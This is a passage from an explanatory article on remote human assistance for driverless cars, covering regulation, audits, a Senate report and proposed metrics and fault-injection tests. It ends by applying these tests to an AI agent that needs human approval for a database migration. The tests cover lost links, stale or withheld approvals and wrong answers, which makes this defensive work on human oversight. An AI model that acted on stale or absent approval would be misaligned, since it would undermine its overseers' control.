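A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. A 2025 law, SB 2807, added state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. Companies must also give emergency services a plan explaining how to reach a fleet support specialist while the vehicles are operating.

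Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not count as driving itself if a person monitors it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A self-driving vehicle can therefore have an on-call supervisor, but not one who watches in order to brake at any moment. For journeys without a responsible person on board, the act provides for licensed operators, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government's 2025 timetable scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027.

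The US has no federal standard for remote assistance, but NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about cars that obstruct emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* also describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened to use its enforcement powers. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases." The published excerpts do not mention remote assistance. More supervisors would help with only some of these failures, because a car that doesn't recognize a flare would not request help with it.

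The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this duty from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The duty does not apply directly to robotaxis, which come under the EU's vehicle rules, and most coding assistants are not high-risk systems.

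### The industry's best practice and Waymo's audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE International, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023. Interiano writes that Aurora led the effort to define the role and follows the resulting best practice. The document allows remote staff to give a vehicle information or advice but not to perform safety-critical functions, and the vehicle alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. It also gives guidance on training and responding to events that trigger a request.

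In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against this best practice. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors spent several days at one of its centers observing training and daily work. They also examined cybersecurity and checked that staff were assisting the cars and not driving them. Waymo writes that the audit confirmed that it follows the best practice, and believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

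Waymo announced the audit result in November 2025. The blackout overwhelmed its staff in December, and a supervisor gave the wrong answer about the school bus in January. The auditors may still have been right, since a company can train its staff well, limit them to advice, and still have too few of them for an emergency. But an audit of procedures mainly checks whether a company does what the best practice recommends. To test whether that is enough, an auditor would have to overload the queue or give a car a wrong answer, which is closer to Wansley's adversarial audit.

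### Seven companies that would not give a number

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published in March by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

| Company | What its letter gives as the reason |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary, though Aurora offers a private briefing |
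| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies count differently, and the figure is confidential |
| Motional | No reason, though it gives the share of requests about stationary obstacles |
| Nuro | Details could create security gaps, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Trade secrets, and the raw number is "not material" because cars resolve most requests themselves |
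| Zoox | No reason |

May Mobility's point about comparability has some merit, because a car that requests confirmation even when its confidence is fairly high will have a higher request rate than one that proceeds without confirmation, and may well be safer. But common definitions would solve this problem. Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would leave out requests that cars resolve themselves.

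German test permits offer a possible compromise. Under the 2022 ordinance, a developer's plan must provide for data on how many alternative maneuvers people released and when. The data go to the vehicle regulator, which can compare companies without publishing their trade secrets.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also criticizes the differences in delay between the companies, whose one-way averages range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It acknowledges that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The full wait for an answer matters more than the one-way delay, but neither the letters nor his office's report gives the longest wait.

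The report also found that Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines, about half of the total, need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. The report raises the question of whether the supervisor in the school bus case had a US license, but that person worked in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. A license is also an imperfect test of whether someone can give good advice. Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability but may still be able to judge a row of cones. An exam on the relevant city's traffic rules would test the necessary knowledge more directly.

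On March 31, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He called it "not inherently unsafe" and said it could be an important backup, but argued that it can add new risks if it lacks proper oversight.

### What to measure

Designers and auditors need figures on whether remote help works, as well as how often it happens. The targets in the next table are illustrative.

| Measure | What to record | What a pass looks like |
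|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per 1,000 miles, divided into those the car resolved, those a person answered, and those that changed the plan | Staff can handle the peak rate, and checks of unassisted decisions find few cases where the car should have asked |
| Response-time tail | The slowest 1 percent and 0.1 percent of waits, and the longest wait | 99.9 percent under a minute, and a safe outcome for the rest |
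| Wrong answers | Errors by type of question, as judged by reviewers with more evidence | Under 0.1 percent where a mistake could injure someone |
| Refused advice | Good suggestions refused and bad ones accepted | Under 5 percent of good ones refused, and no dangerous ones accepted in the test set |
| Harm while waiting | How long each car blocks others, and how many people it holds up | No emergency vehicle delayed, and a falling total for everyone else |

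A company can improve some of these figures without improving its service. It could halve the request rate by programming its cars to act when uncertain instead of requesting help, so an auditor should also examine decisions made without help. It could also shorten the recorded waits by leaving out requests that cars withdraw, which would remove the worst cases from the data. If a car waits three minutes, cancels its request and turns around, the log should show a wait of at least three minutes.

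A large fleet can have many failures even when the success rate is high. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day and answers 99.9 percent of them within a minute, 100 requests still wait longer. The auditor should check where the cars were in those cases and whether they were all waiting at the same time.

Aurora, Motional and Waymo already measure some aspects of their staff's performance. Waymo tracks correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long it takes to connect and to resolve a request. To estimate error rates for rare but dangerous questions, an auditor can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, without sending the staff's responses to a real car. If reviewers find no mistakes in n independent answers, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 answers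 without a mistake. Those answers should all concern the dangerous question, because accuracy on questions about clean cabins is not evidence of accuracy on questions about school buses.

The harm a car causes while it waits for a response needs its own measure, because a long wait may harm nobody. A car that blocks a bus for five minutes delays its 40 passengers by a total of 200 person-minutes. A hundred cars that each wait ten seconds at an empty curb delay nobody else, but they would dominate an average of response times.

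### Five faults to inject

Records of normal operation include few emergencies, so an auditor should also cause faults deliberately, in simulation or on a closed course.

| Fault | How to inject it | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Cut the connection before, during and after an answer, for one car and then for many | Each car reaches a place where it blocks nobody, and ignores any old "go" when the link returns |
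| Surge | Replay a day like the blackout at several times the normal request rate, with real staff | Staff answer urgent requests and emergency calls within 30 seconds, and new rides stop automatically before the queue gets out of hand |
| Wrong answer | Tell a supervisor to report that a bus's extended stop arm is inactive | The car stays put and puts a narrower question to another person |
| Late answer | Hold back a correct "go" for a minute while a cyclist enters the path | The car discards the answer or waits for the cyclist, and asks again if it still needs help |
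| Silence | Deliver the request but let nobody answer | The car moves out of the way at its own time limit and never treats silence as approval |

The wrong-answer test needs at least two versions. In one, the car's cameras show the stop arm clearly, and the car should not act on an answer that contradicts them. In another, glare hides the arm, and the test covers the whole service, which has to get a second opinion based on better evidence before the car moves.

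Waiting at the curb is enough to pass the basic silence test, but the test should also include an ambulance behind the car and fail the car if it stays in the way. The auditor should also combine faults, because several can occur together in a real emergency. The San Francisco blackout cut power to Waymo's own facilities on the same day that it caused the surge in requests, so a realistic drill might close one support center just as requests begin to rise.

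A few successful runs don't show that failures are rare. If a car passes a test 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. Closed-course tests are therefore best for discovering how the system fails, and simulation is best for estimating how often, provided the simulated cars behave like the real ones.

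The same five faults apply to software agents. For the database migration, a tester working on a copy could cut the agent's connection halfway through a batch, send hundreds of approval prompts at once, or approve a command that deletes the wrong column. The tester could also delay a valid approval until a colleague has started using the old column, or leave the request unanswered overnight. The agent passes if, in every case, the shop can still take orders, no price changes twice, and the agent deletes the old column only with a valid approval that still fits the database at that moment.
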